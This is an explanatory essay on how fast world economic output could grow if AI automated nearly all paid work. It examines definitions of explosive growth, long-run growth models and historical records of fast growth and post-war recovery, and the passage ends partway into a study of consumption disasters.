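# How fast world economic output could grow under transformative AI

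## Output, growth rates and what an upper bound means

Gross world product is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. Adjusted for inflation, it has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades. Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how much faster it could grow if AI and robots took over nearly all the work people are now paid to do.

The lowest estimates add less than a percentage point to yearly growth. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, estimated in December 2026 that AI could raise yearly productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 points, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Even that gain depends on firms and workers using AI more widely and intensively than they do now. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*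 (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, assuming no new technology beyond what automation itself requires. People who expect new technology go higher. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* ends with a nanotechnology stage, in which very small machines build whatever structures physics permits and growth could become extremely fast. Estimates that output could double within weeks belong to this end of the range.

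Much of the gap comes from different premises. The OECD started from present levels of AI adoption, while Binder starts from an economy that needs no human workers. Binder argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series of posts behind his article, that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen. He adds that this may be right, but that it is a claim about technology and not about economics. His argument fits forecasts like the OECD's, but it applies less well to economists who grant nearly complete automation and still expect the few remaining tasks to hold output back.

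### How statisticians measure world output

Gross product counts only final goods and services, so that nothing is counted twice. When a steelworks sells steel to a carmaker and the carmaker sells a car to a family, only the car counts, because its price already includes the steel. A machine tool that a factory buys and keeps also counts, as investment. An economy that put nearly everything into new factories could therefore have a huge and fast-growing gross product while people consumed little of it. "Gross" means that statisticians do not subtract wear on existing equipment, so a truck that replaces a scrapped one counts in full.

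Adding up countries' output requires converting it to a common currency. Market exchange rates give India a small weight relative to the quantity of goods and services it produces, because haircuts, rents and meals cost much less there than in the United States. Purchasing power parity instead uses the rate at which two currencies would buy the same basket of goods, which gives poorer countries a larger share of the world total. Since those countries have lately grown faster, world growth comes out higher. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), issued in June, puts world growth in 2026 at 2.5% with market exchange rates and 2.9% with purchasing-power weights.

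A difference of four tenths of a percentage point hardly matters when the question is about 30% growth, but the weights would matter a good deal if automation sharply raised growth in one country first. Suppose one country doubled its output in a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. World output would grow by about 27% if that country made up a quarter of it, but by about 18% if it made up 15%. A large rich country's share can differ by roughly that much between the two methods.

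To remove inflation, statisticians value the output of different years at the same prices, so that the total changes only when quantities change. The World Bank uses average prices and exchange rates from 2010–19. The method works well when relative prices change slowly. Binder does not convert his physical output into GDP, because machines that make more machines would cause the price of goods to fall sharply. His yearly doubling is therefore, strictly, a figure for physical output rather than gross world product.

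The latest official forecast of world growth, published by the OECD on 4 December 2026, is 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the following two years, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock*. The International Monetary Fund's October forecast was similar, at 3.1% for 2026 after 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The World Bank's figures are older and come from the middle of an energy crisis. Its June press release (World Bank, 2026) gave a worst case of 1.3% growth, with longer disruption to energy supplies and severe financial stress. Including that worst case, the official forecasts span about two percentage points.

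### Growth rates and doubling times

If output grows at a steady yearly rate $r$, it multiplies by $1 + r$ each year and doubles every $\ln 2 / \ln(1 + r)$ years, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Calculations of very fast growth often use a continuous growth rate $g$ instead. Output then multiplies by $e^g$ each year, where $e$ is about 2.718, and doubles about every $0.69 / g$ years. A continuous rate of 0.69 per year therefore means about one doubling a year.

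| Growth per year | Continuous rate (per year) | Doubling time | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 0.10 | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 80% | 0.59 | 1.2 years | about 360 times |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year | about 1,000 times |
| 300% | 1.39 | 6 months | about 1 million times |

A continuous growth rate and the equivalent annual percentage are nearly the same number when growth is slow, but the gap widens as growth speeds up, and readers can easily mistake one for the other. A continuous rate of 0.59 per year, a central result in Binder's series, means growth of 80% a year, not 59%, because equipment added in January is already producing more equipment by the summer.

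Annual growth of 30% is also more radical than it looks, because growth compounds. Output would rise about 19-fold in a little over eleven years, an increase that would take a century at 3%.

### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Transformative AI here means AI, with robots where needed, that can do all or nearly all the work that people now do for pay. This definition leaves the growth rate open, whereas some researchers define the term by its effect on growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) cites a draft by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used the term for AI that drives growth of gross world product to roughly 20–30% a year. That definition suited Cotra's purpose, which was to forecast when such AI would arrive. It is circular when the question is how fast growth could be, because it would exclude an AI system that did every job on Earth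 but left growth at 15%.

AI that could do any job would do little to speed up growth if it cost ten times a worker's wage. Binder therefore defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do the work humans do "at a competitive cost".

Davidson defines explosive growth as annual growth in gross world product above 30%, about ten times the present rate. The threshold is a convention, since nothing in economic theory changes at 30% and 25% growth would be almost as far outside historical experience.

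Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tighten the definition by requiring gross world product in some year to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it returned to 100 the next year, growth in the recovery year would be 43%, well over Davidson's threshold, even though the world had only regained what it lost. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's rule, output would have to pass 130, a rise of 86% from the low of 70. They also define output as the figure statistical agencies would report, using methods at least as good as those of today's richest economies and including new products, so a boom in factory production that barely raised the official figures would not qualify.

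### Four meanings of "upper bound"

Writers on the subject use "maximum" or "upper bound" for four different growth rates: the highest on record, the highest that a growth model yields, the highest that a given set of production techniques allows, and the highest that physics allows.

Of these, the historical record is the firmest evidence but the weakest basis for an upper bound, because it shows only what growth was possible under past conditions. World output has never grown at anything near 30% a year. But in the data that Davidson uses, which are rough for early periods, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. An observer in 1400 who assumed that growth could never exceed the highest rate so far would have been wrong by a factor of ten.

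A growth model has a maximum growth rate only if its equations imply one. In a very simple model, output $Y$ is proportional to the stock of capital $K$, so that $Y = AK$. If people invest a share $s$ of output and equipment wears out at the rate $\delta$, capital and output both grow at the rate $sA - \delta$, which cannot exceed $A - \delta$ even if people invest everything. If productivity instead rises with output, so that $A = Y^{\omega}$ with $\omega$ between 0 and 1, the first equation becomes $Y = K^{1/(1-\omega)}$. Each 1% of extra capital then adds more than 1% to output, so the growth rate keeps rising and output becomes infinite at a finite date. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model with this property, in which the economy accumulates data as well as machines. Davidson reports a curve, fitted to estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE, that also reaches infinity,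 by 2047. Since infinite output is impossible, neither result can serve as a maximum. Something outside the equations, such as land, energy or the time it takes to build a factory, would have to slow growth first.

Binder calculates his ceiling from US statistics on what each industry buys from the others and how much equipment it uses. He computes the fastest rate at which all industries could expand together if they reinvested their entire output. Allowing for costlier mining and energy and for construction delays, and assuming plants are staffed around the clock, he gets 0.59 per year, or a doubling every 1.2 years. The calculation assumes today's production techniques but a different mix of industries, with far more machinery and metal and far fewer consumer goods than the present economy produces. In a reply to a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder distinguished this ceiling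 from how fast the economy could grow with the equipment that exists now. He finds that the shift to the new mix would take several years.

Limits from physics are higher. Building an energy system takes energy, so the system cannot multiply faster than it produces the energy needed to build copies of itself. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, so it produces the energy used to make it in ten days. If all of that energy went into making more panels, their number would grow at a continuous rate of 0.1 per day and double in about a week. These numbers are illustrative. The ten-day figure also applies to only one panel design, so it limits only an economy that runs on that panel. A limit from physics alone would have to hold for every design that anyone could build.

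Whether 0.59 per year is an upper or a lower bound depends on what one assumes about techniques. If they stay fixed, it is about the most that an economy with those working hours and building times could achieve. For readers who expect AI to improve techniques quickly, Binder calls it "a conservative lower bound". Both readings are sound, but only as statements about how fast an economy could grow. Actual growth could be slower, even with better techniques. People would consume part of what the machines made, and Binder's illustrative allowance for this cuts the rate from 0.59 to 0.32, or about 38% a year. Regulation, or a failure to automate some kinds of work, could cut it further.

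### Peaks, sustained rates and rises in level

A maximum growth rate also needs a specified duration. One year of 30% growth would satisfy Erdil and Besiroglu's definition and leave the world less than a third richer. Ten such years would multiply output 14-fold and require the materials and energy to support that expansion. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, the economy would reach that size in less than two and a half years. If it went on using oil as it does today, it might reach that rate but could not sustain it for a decade.

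A large rise in the level of output produces a high growth rate only while the rise lasts. Erdil and Besiroglu count such a rise among their main routes to explosive growth, because automating many tasks within a short time would make output surge, perhaps only temporarily. If output rose tenfold over ten years, it would grow 26% a year; over five years, it would grow 58% a year. Afterwards growth could fall back to 3%. Low estimates can also describe a change in the level of output. Binder mentions a widely cited analysis by a Nobel laureate that put AI's contribution to US GDP at about 1% over a decade, or about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

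The distinction between the level of output and its growth rate matters for arguments about bottlenecks. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so that even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. This limits how high output can rise but does not by itself determine how fast. If the limit were four times present output, an economy that reached it in five years would grow by 32% a year, which is explosive growth by either definition. If it took forty years, growth would average 3.5% a year, close to today's rate.

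## The fastest growth on record: the world, countries and cities

### The world economy since 1950

World output has not grown by as much as 7% in any year of the World Bank's annual series, which begins in 1961. The highest figure in Worldometer's copy of the series is 6.57%, in 1964, followed by 6.40% in 1973 and 6.35% in 2021, when economies reopened after the pandemic. The average from 1961 to 2024 was 3.46%, according to Trading Economics.

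Years of fast growth often follow bad years, so longer periods are more informative. The fastest ten years in the series ran from 1963 to 1973, when output rose by 68%, or 5.3% a year. In the ten years to 2023 it rose by 2.8% a year.

The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates go back further than the World Bank's series and weight countries by purchasing power rather than market exchange rates. The regional totals in Maddison (2003), *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, imply that output outside Africa tripled between 1950 and 1973, growing by 4.9% a year. This is the fastest sustained growth of the world economy on record. Part of it was recovery from the war, and population growth contributed almost two percentage points. The boom was unusually widespread. Western Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Latin America all grew by roughly 5% a year, the United States by 3.9% and Japan by 9.3%.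 Between 1973 and 2001, output outside Africa grew by only 3.1% a year.

### Estimates for earlier centuries

Before the nineteenth century, growth was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. The rates below come from Maddison's regional totals, again without Africa, where he considered the statistics weakest.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01% | thousands of years |
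| 1000–1500 | 0.16% | 430 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.33% | 210 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.95% | 73 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1% | 23 years |

Nobody measured output in the year 1000, so historians multiply estimates of population by estimates of output per person. Maddison warned that his figures before 1820 rely more on conjecture than his later ones. The population estimates agree fairly well, but largely because they share a source, a 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison drew heavily on this atlas for everything before 1500. The other long series also come from it, directly or indirectly.

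Income per person is even harder to estimate. The economist Brad De Long inferred it from population growth for his million-year series in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). He used the Malthusian argument that when most people live near subsistence, higher incomes let more children survive, so a growing population is a sign of higher income. He assumed that this link was as strong at all earlier dates as it was between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War.

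David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), objects that the world was already escaping the Malthusian pattern by the nineteenth century. His 2020 paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, also shows that De Long's method fits Maddison's later estimates badly. Maddison estimates that average income fell from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. De Long's method gives a large rise in the first period and hardly any in the second.

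Roodman's own series has similar problems. He assumes an income of $400 a year for everyone before 10,000 BCE and fills the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. As a result, income in his series falls between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. He takes his error ranges from a climate-modelling database, and they run from 1% for the year 2000 to 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

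Even modern figures depend on a judgement about new products. Standard statistics may miss much of the gain from goods such as electric light or antibiotics, so De Long added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth in that period. Roodman left the adjustment out because product quality also improved before 1800, by an amount he could not estimate.

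None of these errors is large enough to remove the acceleration. Growth of 3% a year for a thousand years would multiply output almost seven trillion times, so growth must have been far slower for most of the past. The timing of the acceleration is much less certain. Felice reports in *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* that newer estimates of European income in 1500 are about a third higher than Maddison's. If they are right, Europe grew faster in the late Middle Ages, and more slowly in the three centuries after 1500, than Maddison's figures imply.

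### Steady acceleration or a few growth modes

Researchers have interpreted this history in two ways. In one, growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets bigger. In the other, the economy spends long periods at a roughly constant growth rate and occasionally shifts to a much higher one.

Roodman works with the first. At its core his model makes the growth rate $g$ depend on the level of output $Y$:

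$$g = sY^{B}$$

The growth rate is constant if $B$ is zero and rises with output if $B$ is positive. Roodman adds random shocks, fits the model to about three dozen estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and finds that $B$ is about 0.55. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.55}$, a 46% increase. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a similar relationship, with $B$ between 0.5 and 0.75.

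A rule like this has no maximum growth rate. Without the shocks, output becomes infinite after $1/(Bg)$ years, where $g$ is today's growth rate. Roodman, whose curve Davidson reports, gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

The model's forecast fits recent growth poorly. By the same formula, growth in 2019, where Roodman's data end, would already have had to be about 6.5% a year for output to become infinite 28 years later, but it was 2.7%. If growth instead starts at 3% and $B$ stays at 0.55, output becomes infinite after about 60 years and growth passes 30% around 2080. Roodman found the same problem in his own tests, where observations from the height of the industrial revolution are high in the model's predicted range and those since 1960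 fall lower and lower in it.

An earlier extrapolation of this kind failed. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same type of equation to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and had fallen to 0.9% by 2023, because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Open Philanthropy, summarising Davidson's research, describes a loop that linked population to output, in which more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. From about 1880 higher output stopped producing more people, and since about 1900 economic growth has been roughly constant. Growth models differ on whether AI could restore this loop.

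Roodman does not expect infinite output either. He points out that his model leaves out physical limits on production and how people would change their saving and spending as growth took off. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that collapse is possible.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, prefers the second reading. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he took De Long's series, replaced the oldest population figures, and fitted a combination of three exponential curves to it. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode and every 909 years in the farming mode. In the industrial mode, once fully established, it would double every 6.3 years. Each mode is roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. If another shift of that size followed, output would double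 every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Doubling every two weeks would multiply output by about 67 million in a year.

That estimate depends heavily on how Hanson combines the curves. He also tried a simple sum of four exponentials, with an extra mode between farming and industry. The same reasoning then gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time corresponds to growth of 19% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message announcing the research, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, he wrote in the abstract of Hanson (2000) that the data only "weakly" suggest a doubling time measured in days.

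Hanson prefers the three-curve version, but the four-curve version did better in his own test. Using only data up to 1900, the three-curve version forecast that output would rise 22-fold over the twentieth century, and the four-curve version forecast 35-fold. In De Long's series it rose 37-fold. The three-curve version also overestimates recent growth. In that version the industrial mode overtakes farming in 2020, when world growth should be the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.7% a year. Measured growth around 2020, leaving aside the pandemic swings, was about 3%, or about 3.7% after adding De Long's 0.7 points for new products.

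The more basic objection is that there are so few cases. Three growth modes give only two shifts, and Hanson gets a third only by counting the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, though he concedes that brain size doesn't measure output. One of his prehistoric population figures also looks wrong. He puts the human population at half a million between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, but Roodman got 9.65 million when he multiplied the area and density given in the original source.

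Research on productivity supports part of Hanson's picture. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage, and that this amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These steps resemble growth modes. But between steps, percentage growth slows because the same yearly gain is a smaller share of a larger total. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same result and find that professional forecasts also fit it. If they are right, a new growth mode would need a new step, and ordinary progress would not bring the world closer to 30% growth.

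Of the two readings, the second fits the last century better, since growth has not kept accelerating. Neither supplies a usable ceiling.

### Countries that grew fast for decades

Individual countries have grown much faster than the world. The most systematic survey is *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, by the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers (2013). They use a statistical method to divide each country's history since 1950 into episodes of at least eight years with distinct growth rates. They list 28 episodes in which output per person grew by more than 6% a year. The best known are in East Asia.

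| Economy | Episode | Growth per person, per year | In the next episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| South Korea | 1962–1982 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–1991 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Singapore | 1968–1980 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| China | 1977–1991 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| China | 1991–2010 | 8.6% | still under way in 2010 |

Population growth typically added another one to two percentage points, so total output in these economies grew by about 7% to 10% a year. No large country has kept up a higher rate for decades.

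These countries started far behind the richest ones and could adopt technology that already existed. In Maddison's figures, Japan's output per person rose from 20% of the American level in 1950 to 69% in 1973. By then Japanese firms had copied most of what they could, and Japan's total output grew by only 2.7% a year from 1973 to 2001. China began from a much lower point, at 5% of the American level in 1973, which helps explain why its catch-up growth has lasted longer. The United States could not copy others on that scale, and its output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

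High investment turned the borrowed technology into factories. If an economy's capital is worth two years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, investing 35% of output makes the capital stock grow by 12.5% a year. Once capital is worth three years of output, the same investment rate makes it grow by less than 7% a year. China has invested more than 40% of its output in most years since the early 2000s. Millions of people also left farms, where they had added little to output, to work in the new factories.

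Most fast episodes were short. The median episode in Pritchett and Summers's list lasted nine years, only one year above the minimum their method allows. Median growth afterwards was 2.1% per person, close to the world average. Only two of the 28 episodes gave way to even faster growth: South Korea's in 1982 and China's in 1991. More generally, a country that grew one percentage point faster than others in one decade grew only about 0.3 points faster in the next.

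On that basis, Pritchett and Summers predicted that China's growth per person would fall from nearly 10% a year to about 4% over the following two decades. China has slowed, though more gradually than the median episode suggested. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 4.5% for the year, according to Trading Economics.

This regularity cannot be applied directly to an AI boom, because Pritchett and Summers do not identify a mechanism. They expect rapid growth to slow "because that is what rapid growth does", and they are less confident about how or when. If the slowdowns happened because countries ran out of technology to copy, they would be weak evidence about an economy in which AI was producing new technology. But Pritchett and Summers also suspect a political cause, which could matter in an AI boom too. In countries without reliable courts, investors depend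 on understandings with the people in power, and investment can stop suddenly when those understandings break down.

### Oil booms and boom cities

The highest growth rates have occurred in small economies that brought in from outside what they could not have produced themselves. The three fastest episodes in Pritchett and Summers's list were in Trinidad and Tobago, Gabon and Angola, all producers of oil or gas, where output per person grew by 9% to 10% a year. Gabon's episode lasted from 1968 to 1976, and in the next one its output per person shrank by 2.7% a year.

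Guyana, a South American country with fewer than a million people, has grown faster than any of them. A group of companies led by ExxonMobil began pumping oil off its coast in December 2019. Guyana's output grew by more than 40% in 2020, while the world economy shrank, and by more than 60% in 2022. Asian shipyards supplied the huge vessels that produce the oil, and foreign companies paid for them. Each new vessel adds a large block of output almost at once. If every vessel adds the same amount, percentage growth falls with each one, and the boom ends when the last one arrives. The incomes of Guyanese people have risen much less than output, because gross domestic product includes the share of oil revenue that goes to foreign owners.

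The Chinese city of Shenzhen grew fast for much longer. In 1980 the government set up a special economic zone in part of a mostly rural county next to Hong Kong, where foreign firms could invest on easier terms. According to official figures, output grew by more than 50% a year in the first half of the 1980s, from a very small base, and by an average of about 20% a year over four decades. Over the same four decades the population rose from around 300,000 to more than 17 million, or by about 10% a year. Output per person therefore grew by roughly 9% a year, little more than in China as a whole during its best decades. Shenzhen's total output grew so much faster than China's mainly because so many people moved there.

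The world as a whole cannot import oil vessels, as Guyana did, or draw in workers from elsewhere, as Shenzhen did, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast the world could grow with present technology. It is more relevant to transformative AI, because factories that made robots and computer chips could add to the world's workforce much as migration added to Shenzhen's. The world would still have to build those machines from its own output.

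### From fast economies to a fast world

Growth of world output in a given year is the average of the growth rates of all economies, weighted by their shares of output at the start of the year. Guyana produces so little that growth of 60% there adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the world figure. Suppose instead that economies with 40% of world output grew by 50% in a year and the rest by 3%:

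$$0.4 \times 50\% + 0.6 \times 3\% = 21.8\%$$

The United States and China together produce a little over 40% of world output at market exchange rates. Even if both grew by 50% in one year, faster than any large economy ever has, world growth would stay below 30%. For world growth to reach 30% in the first year, they would have to grow by about 70%.

The average would rise if the boom continued, because the fast economies would make up more of the total each year. After one year at these rates their share would be 49%, and world growth in the second year would be 26%. In the third year it would pass 30%, even though no economy had sped up. Pritchett and Summers calculate that if China and India had kept up their 2000–2010 growth rates while everyone else grew by 2%, the same effect would have raised average world growth from 3.5% in the first decade to 4.45% in the second.

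This arithmetic assumes that the fast economies can grow without the slow ones. Japan and South Korea sold manufactured goods to a much larger outside world and bought oil, ore and machinery from it. Economies with 40% of world output could not rely on the rest of the world as much. If they grew by 50% a year and their need for imported copper grew in proportion, mines elsewhere would have to increase output almost as fast, or copper prices would rise until growth slowed.

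### What a past maximum can show about a new technology

China, a country of a billion people, built housing, power stations and ports and trained workers quickly enough for its output to double every seven or eight years. This shows that a large society can absorb growth of about 10% a year.

The records are much weaker evidence of an upper limit on growth. In every economy on the list, people did the work, and it takes about twenty years to raise and educate a worker. Investment could increase the number of machines by 10% a year or more, but a country's workforce rarely grew by more than 3%, and each additional machine added less output when there were too few people to run it. Transformative AI would remove the limit set by slow workforce growth.

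The catch-up economies had advantages that an AI boom would lack. The technology they needed already existed, foreign firms sold it to them, and foreign customers bought what they made. Several of their governments pushed investment as hard as they could. Even so, none of the large ones sustained growth much above 10% a year for a decade. If a shortage of skilled workers held them back, automation would lift that limit, and past growth records would be a poor guide to future ones. But if the limit was the time needed to build power stations, ports and factories, then 10% is closer to a real constraint, and AI would have to shorten construction before growth could go much higher. National growth rates alone cannot show which it was, because all of these countries faced both problems at once.

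## Recovery from severe shocks, and wartime mobilisation

Economies recovering from a collapse have often grown faster for a few years than the large catch-up economies did, and some have grown by more than 50% in a single year. The United States grew by about 18% a year from 1940 to 1943, although it was already one of the richest countries and had regained its pre-Depression output several years earlier.

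### Why output can rise quickly after a collapse

In a slump, factories and workers produce less than they could. Capacity utilisation is a factory's actual output as a share of what its installed equipment could produce. If utilisation falls from 85% to 60% and later returns to 85%, the factory's output rises by 42% in the recovery without any new machines. This can happen fast because rehiring workers and ordering materials takes weeks or months, whereas building a factory takes years. The growth stops once the equipment is back in normal use.

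Wars and earthquakes destroy equipment as well as idling it. The usual tool for analysing such a loss is the growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. Output $Y$ depends on capital $K$, the number of workers $L$ and their efficiency $A$:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}(AL)^{1-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is usually about one third, so 1% more capital adds only about a third of a percent to output. Capital grows at the rate $sY/K - \delta$, where $s$ is the investment share and $\delta$ is the rate of wear, as before.

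Suppose an economy has capital worth three years of output, invests 24% of output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Its capital then grows by 3% a year, and so does its output if the workforce, adjusted for efficiency, grows at the same rate. Suppose a war then destroys half the capital but leaves the workers and their skills unharmed. Output falls by only 21%, because the workers share the remaining machines. Capital is now worth 1.9 years of output instead of three, and an additional machine adds 59% more output than it did before the war.

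The same investment rate now makes capital grow by 7.7% a year and output by 4.6%. Output regains its old level after about five and a half years, but after 13 years it is still about 10% below where it would have been without the war. Raising investment to 35% of output would increase first-year output growth to 6.5%. Even after a loss of nine tenths of all capital, first-year growth would be only about 13% with the original investment rate.

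Many real recoveries have been faster than that, so scarce capital cannot be the whole explanation. The model treats capital as one uniform quantity, whereas real damage often idles equipment that is still intact. German industry in 1945 still had most of its machinery, but bombing had cut the railways and canals that supplied it with coal. Repairing a bridge in such conditions can restart a mine and several factories, adding far more output than an average investment of the same cost.

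National accounts also make recoveries look better than they are. Gross product includes repairs, as *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) notes, but not the destruction that made them necessary. A country that loses a tenth of its houses and rebuilds them can therefore report faster growth than one that lost nothing. In *When does a disaster become a systemic event?* (2018), rebuilding starts to add to growth at least three months after a disaster, but firms invest too much, and demand drops once they have restored the capital stock. When a disaster destroys more than about 5% of all capital, the direct losses outweigh the stimulus from rebuilding.

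### Rebounds from the Depression to the pandemic

American output fell by 26% between 1929 and 1933. It then grew by 10.8%, 8.9%, 12.9% and 5.1% in the next four years, according to the official figures in DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*. That averages 9.4% a year, as fast as Japan grew during its long boom. But FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* shows that output regained its 1929 level only in 1936. In 1937 it was 5.5% above that level, an average growth of 0.7% a year since 1929. Output then fell by 3.3% in 1938.

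This recovery came from rising productivity as well as from restarting idle plant. The economic historian Alexander Field estimates that between 1929 and 1941, the output manufacturers got from a given amount of labour and capital grew by about 3% a year. The economy could therefore produce more at the end of the 1930s than at the beginning, and much of that potential was still unused when the war began.

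Output fell much further in Germany and Japan. Angus Maddison's yearly estimates put German output in 1946 at little more than a third of its 1944 level. It then grew by 10% to 20% in each of the next four years. Japanese output roughly halved in 1945 and then grew by about 7% to 15% a year until 1950. In both countries, output per person regained its wartime peak only in the mid-1950s. Later growth, including most of Japan's boom, was catch-up rather than recovery. French output grew by about half in 1946, when the country had its ports, railways and imported coal back. That was a faster rise than Germany or Japan had in any single year. These figures are rough because Maddison often interpolated to fill gaps in wartime data.

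Small countries have had even more extreme rebounds. In the World Bank's data, Bosnia's output grew by nearly 90% in 1996, the first full year of peace after its war, and Liberia's roughly doubled in 1997. Rwanda's output halved in 1994, the year of the genocide, and grew by about 35% in 1995, which still left it a third below its 1993 level. Libya's output depends on whether armed groups let its oil flow. It grew by 32.5% in 2017, shrank by 29.4% in 2020 and grew by 28.2% in 2021, according to UESTC's *Developing economies*. Output in 2021 was still almost 10% below its 2019 level, and it shrank by another 15% in 2022.

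The sharpest rebound in world output in the modern data followed the pandemic. Governments had closed businesses that were otherwise sound, so most could reopen with the same staff and equipment. World output fell by 2.8% in 2020, the largest fall in the series that Trading Economics reproduces, and rose by a little over 6% in 2021. *World output growth, 1991–2023*, from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, gives a fall of 3.2% and a rise of 5.9%. Growth averaged between 1.2% and 1.7% a year over the two years, about half the normal rate.

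The World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026) compares the rebound from the pandemic with those after the world recessions of 1975, 1982, 1991 and 2009. Global output per person rose more in 2021 than in the first year of any of the other four recoveries. By 2025 it was 10% above its 2019 level but still about 1% below its earlier trend. Five years after the 2009 recession, which began with a financial crisis, the shortfall was about six times as large. But in more than a quarter of emerging and developing economies, output per person in 2025 was still lower than in 2019.

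### How fast bombed cities recovered

Individual rebounds could be luck, so economists have also looked for patterns across many places. The American bombing of Japan in the Second World War provided an unusually clean test because it hit some cities very hard and spared others. In the 66 targeted cities, it destroyed almost half of all buildings and two thirds of productive capacity. Of the roughly 300 cities with more than 30,000 people, about 80% escaped almost untouched.

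Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), followed the populations of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. They asked whether cities that shrank because of bombing later grew faster than the others. To separate the effect of bombing from other causes of decline, they used only the part of each city's wartime population change that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings. They then regressed the city's growth from 1947 to 1960 on this predicted change. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the loss was permanent, and −1 would mean that the city fully recovered.

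Davis and Weinstein found a coefficient of −1.05, so the typical city had regained its relative size within 15 years of the war. Because fast-growing cities might have attracted more bombs, they also adjusted for growth before the war. With that adjustment, cities had made up about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Reconstruction money explains little of this recovery. Government rebuilding grants contributed less than one percentage point to growth in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which grew by between 55% and 96% from 1947 to 1960.

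Most of the people had survived. In cities with any casualties, deaths averaged 1% of the population, and the rest of the decline was mostly refugees who could come back. The atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of Hiroshima's residents and destroyed more than two thirds of its built-up area, but the city also returned to its pre-war growth path, though somewhat later than other cities. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* reports that economic activity within Hiroshima returned to its old pattern within five years, even though the bomb had completely destroyed the centre.

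In a later study of 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically regained even the particular industries they had lost. Bombed West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, but East German cities, under central planning, did not, according to research by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2004) described in Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*.

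These studies measure each city's share of a national total, so they cannot show how fast Japan as a whole grew. Every city could have regained its share while the country stayed poor. But the studies do support the assumption in Solow's model that an economy can replace buildings and machines if its people and their knowledge survive. The cities took 15 to 20 years to recover, which is also a reason not to read too much into a year or two of rapid growth at the start of a recovery.

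### How much of the loss is permanent

Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, measured national recoveries using yearly data on household consumption per person in 24 countries since 1890. They included only countries with unbroken records through the world wars. Their statistical model separates the temporary part of each fall in consumption from the permanent part. They identified 53 disasters, most of them during the two world wars and the Great Depression.

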